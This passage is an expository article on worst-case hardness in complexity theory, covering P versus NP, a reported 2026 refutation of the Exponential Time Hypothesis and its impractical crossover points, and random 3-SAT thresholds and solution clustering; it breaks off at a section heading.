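# When worst-case hardness matters: average-case, parameterized and approximation results, and their limits

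## What a worst-case hardness result says and what it leaves open

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory and other resources a computer needs to solve a problem. Many of its best-known results show that, if an unproved assumption holds, no efficient method solves every case of scheduling, route planning, finding the most likely explanation of some evidence, or many other tasks that an intelligent agent faces. Researchers call this worst-case hardness. Yet airlines schedule crews and delivery firms plan routes every day, using programs for these same problems. Computer scientists have several theories of how both can be true, and all of them start from the exact wording of a hardness result.

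### Problems, instances and running time

A *problem* in this field is a general question, and an *instance* is one concrete input to it. In the travelling salesman problem, the input is a set of cities and the distances between them, and the goal is to find the shortest round trip that visits each city once. One instance has four cities at the corners of a rectangle 3 km by 4 km, so each diagonal is 5 km. There are only three different round trips. The trip around the edge is 14 km long, and the two that cross the middle are 16 km and 18 km.

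The other standard example comes from logic. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a whole formula true. In 3-SAT the formula is a list of clauses, each with three variables or negated variables, and every clause must come out true. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official description of the question for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize, gives a small instance. With the letters changed, it reads:

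(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or d) and (not a or not c or not d)

Setting a and b to true and c and d to false satisfies all four clauses. So do eight of the other fifteen assignments, which makes this an easy instance. Some formulas have no solution. The survey *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) gives one with six short clauses, which together require that at least one of x, y and z is true, at least one is false, x equals y, and y equals z.

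Trying every possibility works on instances of this size but soon takes too long as they grow. For n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 round trips, or 181,440 for ten cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for twenty. A computer that checks a billion trips a second would need almost two years for twenty cities and about 140 trillion years for thirty. In SAT, each extra variable doubles the number of assignments.

Theorists describe an algorithm's speed by how its running time grows with the length of its input. Let T(n) be the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any input of length n. The algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if there is a fixed number k such that T(n) ≤ nᵏ + k for every n. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, eventually overtakes every polynomial. At a billion steps per second and n = 100, n³ steps take a thousandth of a second, while 2ⁿ steps take 40 trillion years. Because T(n) is a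 maximum, a single slow input of length n determines its value, however fast the algorithm runs on all the others.

Theorists equate efficient computation with polynomial time partly for convenience. Aaronson explains that a program that calls one polynomial-time procedure from inside another still runs in polynomial time, and that the same problems can be solved in polynomial time on any ordinary type of computer.

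### P, NP and reductions

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" instance has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. SAT belongs to NP because a satisfying assignment is such a certificate, which we can check by substituting its values into the formula. Travelling salesman belongs to NP when posed as a yes-or-no question, such as "is there a round trip of 14 km or less?", for which the trip itself is the certificate. Listing all three trips shows that the rectangle has no trip of 13 km, but nobody knows a short certificate that would prove a "no" answer for every large map.

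Restricting attention to yes-or-no questions loses little generality. With a fast method for deciding whether formulas are satisfiable, one can also find a solution, when one exists, by fixing the variables one at a time. One sets a to true, checks whether the formula can still be satisfied, switches a to false if it cannot, and moves on to b. Likewise, with a fast method for answering "is there a trip of at most this length?", one can find the shortest length by asking a modest number of such questions.

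Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse holds, so that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Practical problems are linked to this question by *reductions*. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, suppose only some pairs of n towns have a direct road between them, and the road problem is to decide whether a round trip by road can visit every town exactly once. Setting the distance between two towns to 1 if they have a direct road and 2 if they don't turns this into the travelling salesman problem of finding a round trip of length at most n. Such a trip exists exactly when the round trip by road does, so a fast algorithm for travelling salesman would also solve the road problem quickly.

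A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Cook proved in 1971 that SAT and 3-SAT are NP-complete. He took an arbitrary NP problem and wrote the computation that checks its certificates as one long formula, with variables for the unknown certificate. Richard Karp extended the result to 20 more problems a year later, and Leonid Levin independently arrived at similar ideas. The list now includes tens of thousands of problems, according to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026). A fast algorithm for any one of these problems would give fast algorithms for all of them.

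A reduction can also prove a problem hard using only a narrow class of inputs. The translation above produces only maps on which every distance is 1 or 2. These maps are enough to prove travelling salesman NP-hard, but the proof doesn't establish whether the problem is hard on maps of Germany.

### The four parts of a hardness result

For travelling salesman, NP-hardness amounts to the following sentence. If P ≠ NP, then no algorithm finds

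1. on every instance
2. the exact shortest trip
3. within polynomial time
4. as the number of cities grows without limit.

A method that gives up any one of the four conditions does not conflict with the theorem. Roughgarden writes in a chapter of the textbook *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms* that if P ≠ NP, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem gives a wrong answer on some inputs, takes more than polynomial time on some inputs, or both. There must be infinitely many of these bad inputs, because a programmer could store the answers to a finite number in a table. But the theorem leaves open what share of all inputs they make up and whether any of them arise in practice.

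Most of the work on the gap between theory and practice relaxes the requirement that an algorithm succeed on every instance. Researchers have studied random inputs, worst-case inputs with a little random noise added, and inputs with structure typical of industrial problems. Cook points out that even if P ≠ NP, every NP problem might have a polynomial-time algorithm that works on "most" inputs. Such algorithms would bring most of the benefits of P = NP, but could also make cryptography impossible.

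Approximation algorithms drop the requirement that a solution be optimal. In the rectangle, a driver who takes the 16 km trip travels about 14% further than necessary. In Aaronson's unsatisfiable formula, setting all three variables to true satisfies five of the six clauses. Similarly, game theorists sometimes accept an approximate equilibrium in place of an exact one. But Aaronson notes that for many NP problems, even getting within a reasonable factor of the optimum is impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP.

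Other methods give exact answers but may take more than polynomial time. A fixed-parameter algorithm's running time is exponential only in some feature of the instance, which may be small even when the instance is large. The leading SAT solvers often finish quickly, although they have no polynomial-time guarantee.

Worst-case hardness describes how running time grows as instances get larger without limit, so it applies to infinite families of instances, not to any single one. For any one map, there is a very fast program that only prints the best trip for that map. A user with 200 cities has to find out separately whether the running time is already a problem at that size.

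Aaronson accepts that good heuristics exist for many practical problems but adds two warnings. Cryptographers build instances to defeat heuristics, and everyday experience is a biased sample because people don't attempt searches they think are hopeless. One of his examples in 2017 was a brute-force search for a formal proof, up to a billion lines long, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic proved the conjecture in November 2026, but that settles only one instance, and finding proofs in general remains as hard as it was.

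### The assumption that P ≠ NP

Every conclusion so far assumes that P ≠ NP. The question was still open as of 3 December 2026, and Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity, called it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof, by people or machines.

Two related questions were answered that autumn. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT on n variables needs time exponential in n. NP-hardness results still hold, because they rule out only polynomial time, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. In November, both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, which is computed from a square table of numbers using the determinant formula without the minus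 signs. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent by additions and multiplications alone takes more than polynomially many operations. Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, which is why Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), thinks P versus NP remains far out of reach.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is less sure that a proof is far away. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP was 97% before the October refutation, 95% after it, and 96% after the November proofs. It is still reasonable to treat P ≠ NP as very probably true, though a related conjecture that many researchers relied on has just turned out to be false.

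Resolving P versus NP might also matter less in practice than the prize suggests. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. Or, as Fortnow remarks, P ≠ NP could hold while SAT solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

### One number or a whole profile

Roughgarden argues against relying on worst-case analysis alone. Let PERF(A, z) denote the performance of algorithm A on instance z. These values over all instances make up the algorithm's *performance profile*. Worst-case analysis keeps only the worst value in the profile for each input size.

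Comparing algorithms by their worst cases can hide which one is faster on the inputs someone actually has. Merge sort takes on the order of n log n steps on any list of n items. Insertion sort takes on the order of n² steps in general, but only n if the list is already in order. For a million items, that is roughly 20 million steps for merge sort and anywhere from a million to a trillion for insertion sort. Merge sort has the better worst case, so it is a sound choice when the order of the data is unknown, but it is a poor choice for someone whose lists arrive almost in order.

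The worst-case number ranks the two sorting methods sensibly, but it can't distinguish between two rules for caching. A computer keeps a small number k of data blocks, called pages, in fast memory. When a program requests a page that is not there, the computer must fetch it from slow memory and evict another to make room. Textbooks recommend evicting the page that has gone unused for longest, and in practice this rule causes fewer misses than evicting the page that arrived first. Yet an adversary can make any fixed rule of this kind miss every time by always requesting a page it has just evicted. Both rules therefore have a worst-case miss rate of 100%, while a planner who knew all future requests would miss at most one time in k.

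Real programs, by contrast, tend to return to pages they used a moment ago. To account for this, Susanne Albers and colleagues (2005) considered only sequences in which any w consecutive requests involve at most f(w) different pages, where f grows more slowly than w. For each such f and each cache size, they proved that evicting the longest-unused page achieves the best miss rate that any fixed rule can guarantee, and that evicting the earliest arrival sometimes does worse. In an example from Roughgarden's *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (2018), f(w) is the square root of w, the cache holds 10,000 pages, and the miss rate never exceeds 1%. This is still a worst-case guarantee, but over a smaller set of inputs, and finding out whether a given program's requests belong to that set requires measuring them.

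Roughgarden makes a similar point about clustering, the problem of sorting data points into natural groups. Almost every mathematical version of it is NP-hard, yet simple programs regularly find the groups that people consider correct. One explanation is that clustering is hard only when the data have no meaningful groups, and then failure doesn't matter. Theorists have made part of this explanation precise by showing that several standard versions can be solved in polynomial time if the best grouping stays the same whenever each distance is multiplied by its own factor between 1 and 2. This condition is strong and not easy to check on real data.

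A good worst-case guarantee holds for every user, including those who know nothing about their data, and the pursuit of such guarantees has produced thousands of useful algorithms. When the guarantee is bad or impossible, worst-case analysis predicts failures that rarely occur. It may also recommend the wrong method, as it does for linear programming, where the simplex method is exponentially slow on contrived inputs but excellent on ordinary ones. Roughgarden traces this to an implicit "Murphy's Law" model of data, in which an adversary who knows the algorithm picks the input, and considers that model paranoid outside security.

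The same disagreement appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some writers infer from hardness results that no agent, however clever, can do much better than people at the tasks that matter. Others reply that agents never meet the worst case. Aaronson observes that a machine could outdo people with imperfect heuristics, as long as they were better than the ones people use.

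## Asymptotic bounds and the problem sizes that occur

Hardness results concern growth rates. A program with a better growth rate than another is certain to be faster only on inputs above some size, called the *crossover point*. If no one will ever have an input that large, the program with the worse growth rate is the better one to use.

### A crossover in numbers

Suppose one program takes 1.05ⁿ steps on an input of size n, and another takes n⁶. The first is exponential and the second polynomial. At a billion steps per second, their running times are:

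| n | 1.05ⁿ steps | n⁶ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | under a microsecond | 17 minutes |
| 400 | 0.3 seconds | 47 days |
| 826 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2,000 | 8 × 10²⁵ years | 2,000 years |

The exponential program is faster than the polynomial one at every input size from n = 2 to n = 825. At the size where the polynomial program becomes faster, both take ten years to run.

Theorists usually leave out constant factors, which also affect the crossover point. If each step of the exponential program takes 1,000 times as long, the crossover drops from 826 to 656. Constants in the exponent have a larger effect, and changing 1.05ⁿ to 1.10ⁿ lowers the crossover from 826 to 373.

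A polynomial bound can be useless in practice. At a billion steps per second, an algorithm that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would need 40 trillion years for n = 2. Improving a bound can also make no practical difference. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks the best known running times, lists an algorithm that OpenAI published in September 2026 for multiplying two n-digit numbers. The previous record was on the order of n log n steps, and the new algorithm lowers the power of log n from 1 to 1 − δ, where δ is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. Even if the constant factors were equal, the new algorithm would save 1% of the work only once log n exceeded e to the power 6 × 10⁵².

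Exponential algorithms can improve a great deal and stay exponential. On a 3-SAT formula with n variables, an algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985 takes about 1.618ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ (John D. Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). The best randomized algorithm before October 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ. For 100 variables, at a billion steps per second and ignoring smaller factors, exhaustive search would take about 40 trillion years, the 1985 algorithm 25,000 years, and the randomized algorithm seven minutes.

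### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that the base cannot fall arbitrarily close to 1. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

The strong version, SETH, states that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT, where clauses have k variables each, in 2^((1 − ε)n) steps. If so, no algorithm does much better than exhaustive search as clauses get longer. This fitted the evidence, because the saving from every known method shrank roughly in proportion to 1/k, as Vyas and Williams (2020) explain in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*. Ryan Williams nevertheless believed SETH was false, and called this a minority opinion in an earlier talk, *On the Strong Exponential*.

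Both hypotheses are false. For every fixed k, OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a k-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses has a solution, and even counts the solutions, in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

Here O(x) means "at most some constant times x". Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √(log n), which tends to zero, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any c > 0, but very slowly. With natural logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent is 0.71n for a million variables and 0.36n for 10¹⁰⁰ variables. The older 1.307ⁿ algorithm has an exponent of about 0.39n. Even with that favorable constant, the new bound would become smaller than the old one only at around 10⁷⁹ variables, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

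Anthropic reached the same result separately. According to its paper *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Anthropic released the paper on 27 October, a day after OpenAI's announcement. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. People have since written simpler versions, including an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which John D. Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

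### How the algorithm works

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates the main idea with the formula (a or b) and (b or c), which five of the eight possible assignments satisfy. These can be counted by arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) is 1 if the first clause holds and 0 if it doesn't, and 1 − (1 − b)(1 − c) does the same for the second clause. Multiplying the two expressions and summing the product over all eight assignments gives 5.

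If the clauses had no variables in common, we could count each clause's solutions separately and multiply the counts. They share b, so the algorithm changes the formula gradually. In the second clause only, it replaces b with (1 − T)b + Tc, where T is a number it can choose. At T = 0 this is the original formula. At T = 1 the second clause is "c or c", which doesn't involve b. The first clause then has three solutions in a and b, and the second has one in c, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3.

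For other values of T the total doesn't count anything, but it is still a polynomial in T, in this case 5 − 2T. At T = 1, where the problem splits, the algorithm computes the value 3 and the slope −2, then extrapolates to T = 0 to get 5.

Large formulas are harder to split because their clauses tie all the variables together. The algorithm looks for values of T at which the variables fall into groups, and each clause depends on one group plus a few summaries of the others, such as how many of their variables are true. It then has three costs to balance:

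- trying all assignments within a group, which doubles with each extra variable
- going through every combination of values for the summaries
- computing slopes and higher derivatives, which it needs because there are too few suitable values of T to fix the polynomial from its values alone.

OpenAI's construction keeps all three well below 2ⁿ by using a number of groups that grows roughly like √(log n) / (log log n)². Each group therefore contains a shrinking fraction of the variables, which is enough to refute ETH. But if the hidden constant is 1, that expression stays above 1 only once n reaches about 10²³⁹⁰. An appendix to OpenAI's paper derives the slightly better bound given above by a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

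### Where the new algorithms start to help

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the claimed refutation's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. The version in the appendix tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The version in the main text does so below about 2^(10¹⁰) variables.

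Dias and Lima also trace the first threshold to a single setting. The algorithm takes the base-2 logarithm of n + m, rounds it up, divides by 2¹⁷ = 131,072 and rounds down. While the result is zero, the program can't use the faster procedure and falls back on exhaustive search. Even past this threshold, they find that for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees no improvement on 2ⁿ until the logarithm of n + m exceeds a billion.

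Anthropic's algorithm has smaller crossover points, but they are also far too large to occur in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compares it with the best older algorithms. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin's improvements lower the crossover from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to 2⁴²⁰. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is still 2 to the power 8.6 billion. Majdoddin also shows that no algorithm in a broad class containing Anthropic's can beat the older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, however good its constants.

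The refutation of ETH left every formula that fits in a computer as hard as it was before. If the best solvers could not solve a formula in September 2026, they still can't, unless someone has improved them for other reasons. ETH was therefore never the reason that formula was hard. The success of SAT solvers was not evidence against ETH either, while people still believed it. Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024), in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, taught the hypothesis alongside the observation that solvers often handle practical formulas very efficiently but still take exponential time on some of them.

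A later algorithm based on the same ideas might be usable, but the present ones have little in common with practical solvers, which depend on structure in the formula. Dias and Lima illustrate this with a chain of clauses, (x₁ or not x₂) and (x₂ or not x₃) and so on, whose solutions a simple program can count in linear time. Even on this chain, one form of OpenAI's method needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/3)) steps for some constant c, because it saves time by balancing the three amounts of computation and makes no use of the formula's simplicity.

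### Results that depended on ETH

Researchers had used ETH to derive hundreds of other lower bounds, including those for fixed-parameter algorithms and for finding approximate Nash equilibria. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow cautions that the refutation of ETH leaves these bounds unproven but not necessarily false, and each one needs checking separately.

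Some ETH-based lower bounds have turned out to be false. An independent set is a set of points in a network with no direct links between them. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), finding the largest one translates into 3-SAT efficiently enough that the new algorithms solve it in subexponential time. A clique is a set of points that are all linked to each other. Swapping links and non-links turns one problem into the other, so the old lower bound of 2 to the power of a constant times n on the time needed to find the largest clique is also false.

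Many other bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form under an older assumption. In 1990 Stearns and Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis, that no algorithm solves SAT formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1 − ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because their exponent grows more slowly than n but faster than n^0.99. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show how to derive these weaker bounds from the hypothesis.

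One example is the problem of visiting every town exactly once by road, on a map where no roads cross. A known reduction turns a formula of size s into such a map with about s² towns. An algorithm that solved maps with N towns in 2^(N^0.4) steps would therefore solve the formula in about 2^(s^0.8) steps, which the hypothesis rules out. The same argument works with any constant below 0.5 in place of 0.4. ETH gives a slightly stronger result, ruling out every algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √N.

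Fortnow also cautions that the new algorithms apply to k-SAT and do not speed up NP problems in general. The best algorithms for travelling salesman still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities. Those for subset sum (deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target) still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers. Both problems reduce to 3-SAT, but the reduction adds too many variables for the new algorithms to help.

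For travelling salesman, writing down a round trip takes about n log n bits, since each of the n positions needs a city's number. If a formula has that many variables, the exponent in the new bound becomes roughly n √(log n) log log n, which is worse than the n in the old 2ⁿ method. Fortnow notes that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the power of n tends to zero, and the new algorithms are much slower than that. But the old method is already useful at small sizes. It solves thirty cities in minutes at most, which is too many cities for a program that tries every trip.

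### Hardness assumptions within polynomial time

Two similar assumptions, about problems that are easy by the standards of P versus NP, were disproved earlier in October. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the standard method takes on the order of n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the standard method takes on the order of n³ steps. Theorists had conjectured that no algorithm could lower either exponent by any fixed amount.

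The evidence for the 3SUM and APSP conjectures was weaker than the evidence for P ≠ NP. Each problem had around 15 to 20 others known to be equivalent to it, according to Bill Gasarch in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), and many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. But neither problem had a counterpart to Cook's theorem, which shows that every problem in NP reduces to SAT.

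*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both conjectures with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered. For whole numbers of moderate size, it lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Both results follow from a faster way to multiply long, thin tables of numbers. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) then gave a different approach to 3SUM and extended it to k-SUM, which asks whether k numbers add up to zero, for every odd k from 3 upwards.

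These savings are also tiny at ordinary sizes. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only 1.6% less than n², and for a network of a million points, n^2.9995 is 0.7% less than n³. Halving the work would require about 10³⁷⁶ numbers or 10⁶⁰² points, even if each step of the new algorithms took no longer than a step of the old ones.

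## Random satisfiability problems and where the hard ones lie

Growth rates describe the hardest instance of each size. To learn about typical instances, researchers generate random formulas, run a program on them and record how much work it does. In the early 1990s, they found through such experiments that the work peaks where random formulas switch from having solutions to having none.

### Random k-SAT and its threshold

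A random k-SAT formula with n variables has m clauses, drawn independently. Each clause contains k different variables chosen at random, each negated with probability 1/2. As the number of clauses per variable, m/n, increases, large random formulas switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. The value of m/n at which this happens is the *satisfiability threshold*.

A short calculation gives an upper bound on the 3-SAT threshold. Each clause rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, and all m clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ. There are 2ⁿ assignments, so the average number of solutions is 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ. The probability that a formula has a solution can't exceed this average. For 100 variables and 600 clauses, the average is about 1/49,000, so at most about one such formula in 49,000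 is satisfiable. As n grows, the average tends to zero whenever m/n is above ln 2 / ln(8/7), which is about 5.19.

Experiments put the actual threshold near 4.27. The cavity method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that still lacks a general proof, predicts about 4.267. Between 4.27 and 5.19, the average number of solutions is misleading because a few formulas have enormous numbers of them. For 1,000 variables and a ratio of 4.5, the average is about 10⁴⁰, although almost all of these formulas have no solution.

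### What is proved about the threshold

Ehud Friedgut proved in 1999 that the switch is sharp, meaning that the ratios at which the share of satisfiable formulas falls below 90% and below 10% become arbitrarily close as n grows (Vorobyev, 2026, *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*). His theorem did not rule out that the location of the switch keeps moving as n grows. Ding, Sly and Sun (2022) ruled this out for all sufficiently large k in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*. They also showed that the threshold equals the physicists' prediction, which for large k is close to 2ᵏ ln 2 − 0.85.

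The question stayed open for smaller values of k, including 3, until 2026, when Gaia Carenini proved that a fixed threshold exists for every k from 3 upwards. OpenAI then published a different proof, which Gamarnik (2026) rewrote for human readers in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*.

The proof uses *frozen* variables, which have the same value in every solution. A new clause makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable only if all k of its variables are frozen at values that make the clause false. If f variables are frozen, a random clause does this with probability (f/2n)ᵏ. If we add clauses one at a time, the average number of frozen variables is at most of order n^(1/k), so different random formulas become unsatisfiable after nearly the same number of clauses. For 3-SAT, the typical variation is at most of order n^(5/6) clauses, a vanishing fraction of n.

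The last step compares large formulas with small ones. If we split the variables into two groups and replace each clause with a random one that uses variables from only one group, the chance that the formula is satisfiable can only fall. So the switch for a large formula can't come at a much lower ratio than it does for both of the smaller formulas. Since the ratio also can't grow without limit, it must settle at a fixed value.

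OpenAI's argument doesn't give that value. For 3-SAT, the proved lower bound is 3.52, which comes from analysing algorithms that find solutions. Vorobyev proved the upper bound of 4.268 in October 2026, with a Lean proof. The best previous upper bound was 4.4898.

### Why search is easy, then hard, then easier

Peter Cheeseman, Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor reported in 1991 that hard instances are concentrated near such switches. They ran search programs on random instances of graph colouring, k-SAT, travelling salesman and Hamiltonian circuit, the problem of visiting every town once by road. For each problem they varied one feature of the instances, such as the average number of roads per town. The slow runs clustered around a critical value of that feature.

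When Mitchell, Selman and Levesque published *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992), researchers in artificial intelligence disagreed about what NP-hardness meant for them, and some argued that any usable program would have to give something up. They ran a complete search procedure on random 3-SAT formulas with 20, 40 and 50 variables over a range of clause-to-variable ratios. The median effort was highest at a ratio of about 4.3, where roughly half the formulas were satisfiable, and fell on both sides.

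Their program was a simplified version of the Davis–Putnam procedure. It guesses a value for one variable, deletes the clauses that the guess satisfies, and removes the variable from the remaining clauses. If a clause has only one variable left, the program sets that variable to the value the clause requires, a step called unit propagation. If a clause has no variables left, the program has reached a contradiction, so it goes back and tries the other value of its latest guess. The number of branches in this search measures the work.

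In random 3-SAT each variable appears in 3m/n clauses on average, and setting it shortens about half of them.

- At a ratio of 2, a guess shortens about three clauses. Solutions are plentiful, so most guesses leave at least one available, and the program usually reaches it without going back.
- At 4.3, a guess shortens six or seven clauses. Solutions are scarce or absent, so an early guess is often wrong, but the contradiction appears only after many more guesses. The program has to exhaust a large tree of possibilities before it can reverse the early mistake.
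- At 8, a guess shortens about twelve clauses. Unit propagation soon sets many other variables, and contradictions appear after fewer guesses. The tree is smaller, though its size still grows exponentially with n at any fixed ratio, for reasons that belong with the limits of SAT solvers.

Random 2-SAT has a threshold at a ratio of 1, yet a linear-time algorithm solves every 2-SAT formula, so a threshold alone doesn't make formulas hard. To explain how 3-SAT differs, Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues, in *2+ P-SAT*, studied the variables that keep the same value in all the best assignments, those that violate the fewest clauses. As the ratio passes the threshold, the share of such variables grows gradually from zero in 2-SAT but jumps from zero to about a half in 3-SAT. They suggested that this jump could explain the long running times, since a program that guesses one of these variables wrongly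 can't recover without undoing the guess.

### Rare hard formulas in the easy region

The median conceals some extreme cases. Gent and Walsh (1994), in *The Hardest Random SAT Problems*, ran the same simplified procedure on 100,000 random 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables at each of two ratios:

| Clauses per variable | Satisfiable | Median branches | Mean branches | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
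| 2.0 | 100% (rounded) | 1 | 2.34 | 98,996 |
| 4.3 | 57% | 125 | 146 | 1,670 |

The slowest formula at the easy ratio, 2.0, took nearly 60 times as many branches as the slowest at the hard ratio, 4.3. It accounts for about 42% of all the branches at 2.0. Only that formula needed more than 1,000 branches at 2.0, compared with 21 formulas at 4.3.

Such cases were more common in a model where clauses vary in length. One formula with 100 variables took over 350 million branches and about a week of computing, according to *Easy problems are sometimes hard* (Gent and Walsh, 1994). That was more than the same program needed for a thousand 100-variable formulas from the hard region of random 3-SAT combined.

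The formula had a solution, but the program's first guess excluded it. The program then used all but one of its branches to show that the remaining subproblem had no solution, although a proof with only two branches existed. When Gent and Walsh shuffled the clauses and renamed the variables, the program solved more than half of the new versions on its first branch. So the formula was extremely hard for this program only when written in certain ways.

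Gent and Walsh attribute these cases to a lack of visible constraints. In 50-variable random 3-SAT, the program deduced the fewest values per guess, 3.7 on average, at a ratio of 2.4. A wrong guess there can go undetected for a long time. With a better rule for choosing which variable to guess, the problem appeared only in larger formulas. In mixed-length formulas with 250 variables, the worst case took 907,614 branches at a ratio of 2.6 but only 576 at 3.8, where the median peaked.

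The pattern also depends on the type of algorithm. Gent and Walsh found no strong sign of the same extreme cases with GSAT, a local search program that starts from a complete assignment and changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of failed clauses. GSAT can't prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, so it never spends a long time exhausting an unsatisfiable subproblem. *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances* (Achlioptas, Gomes and colleagues, 2000) found that local search still has a hard region, with an easy-hard-easy pattern on formulas built to have solutions.

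### Clusters of solutions and survey propagation

Near the threshold, formulas that do have solutions can still be hard to solve, and physicists have explained this by the way the solutions are arranged. Zhan (2026), in *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT*, gives an example with three variables:

(not a or b or c) and (a or not b or c) and (a or b or not c)

These clauses exclude exactly the assignments in which one variable is true and two are false, leaving five solutions. Changing one variable in "all true" gives any of the three solutions with two true variables. Changing any one variable in "all false" gives an excluded assignment, so "all false" forms a *cluster* by itself.

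The cavity method predicts that the solutions of large random 3-SAT formulas break up into exponentially many clusters at a clause-to-variable ratio of about 3.86, well below the satisfiability threshold. Moving from one cluster to another means changing a constant fraction of the variables in one step. Physicists blame this clustering for trapping local search in assignments that violate a few clauses and that no small change improves.

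Mézard, Mora and Zecchina (2005), in *Clustering of Solutions in the Random Satisfiability Problem*, proved that gaps between solutions exist for k = 8. They extended the calculation that gave 5.19 to pairs of solutions. If two assignments differ in a fraction x of their variables, both satisfy a random clause with probability

1 − 2^(1−k) + 2^(−k)(1 − x)ᵏ.

Multiplying the m-th power of this by the number of such pairs gives the average number of pairs of solutions at that distance. For k = 8 and a ratio of 166.1, the average at x = 0.13 is about e^(−0.009n), so large formulas almost surely have no pair of solutions that differ in 13% of the variables. A second argument shows that some pairs are much closer and others differ in about half of the variables. The predicted threshold for k = 8 is 176.5, so this gap in distances appears while formulas still have solutions.

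The cavity method also led to an algorithm called *survey propagation*. For each clause and each variable in it, the algorithm estimates the fraction of clusters in which none of the clause's other variables satisfy it, so this variable must. It updates each estimate from the neighbouring ones until the estimates stop changing. Then it fixes the variable most strongly biased towards one value, simplifies the formula and repeats the process. Once the estimates no longer favour any value, a local search program assigns the remaining variables.

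Mézard and colleagues report that survey propagation solved formulas with a million variables at a ratio of 4.25. That is within half a percent of the predicted threshold and far above 3.86, so clustering doesn't make formulas hard for every algorithm. Random XOR-SAT has proven clusters too, yet it is easy at every ratio. Each of its constraints fixes whether an odd or even number of its variables are true, so the elimination method for linear equations finds a solution in polynomial time. The evidence for survey propagation's success on 3-SAT is experimental, however, and the algorithm, like GSAT, can't show that a formula has no solution.

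### The gap for large k

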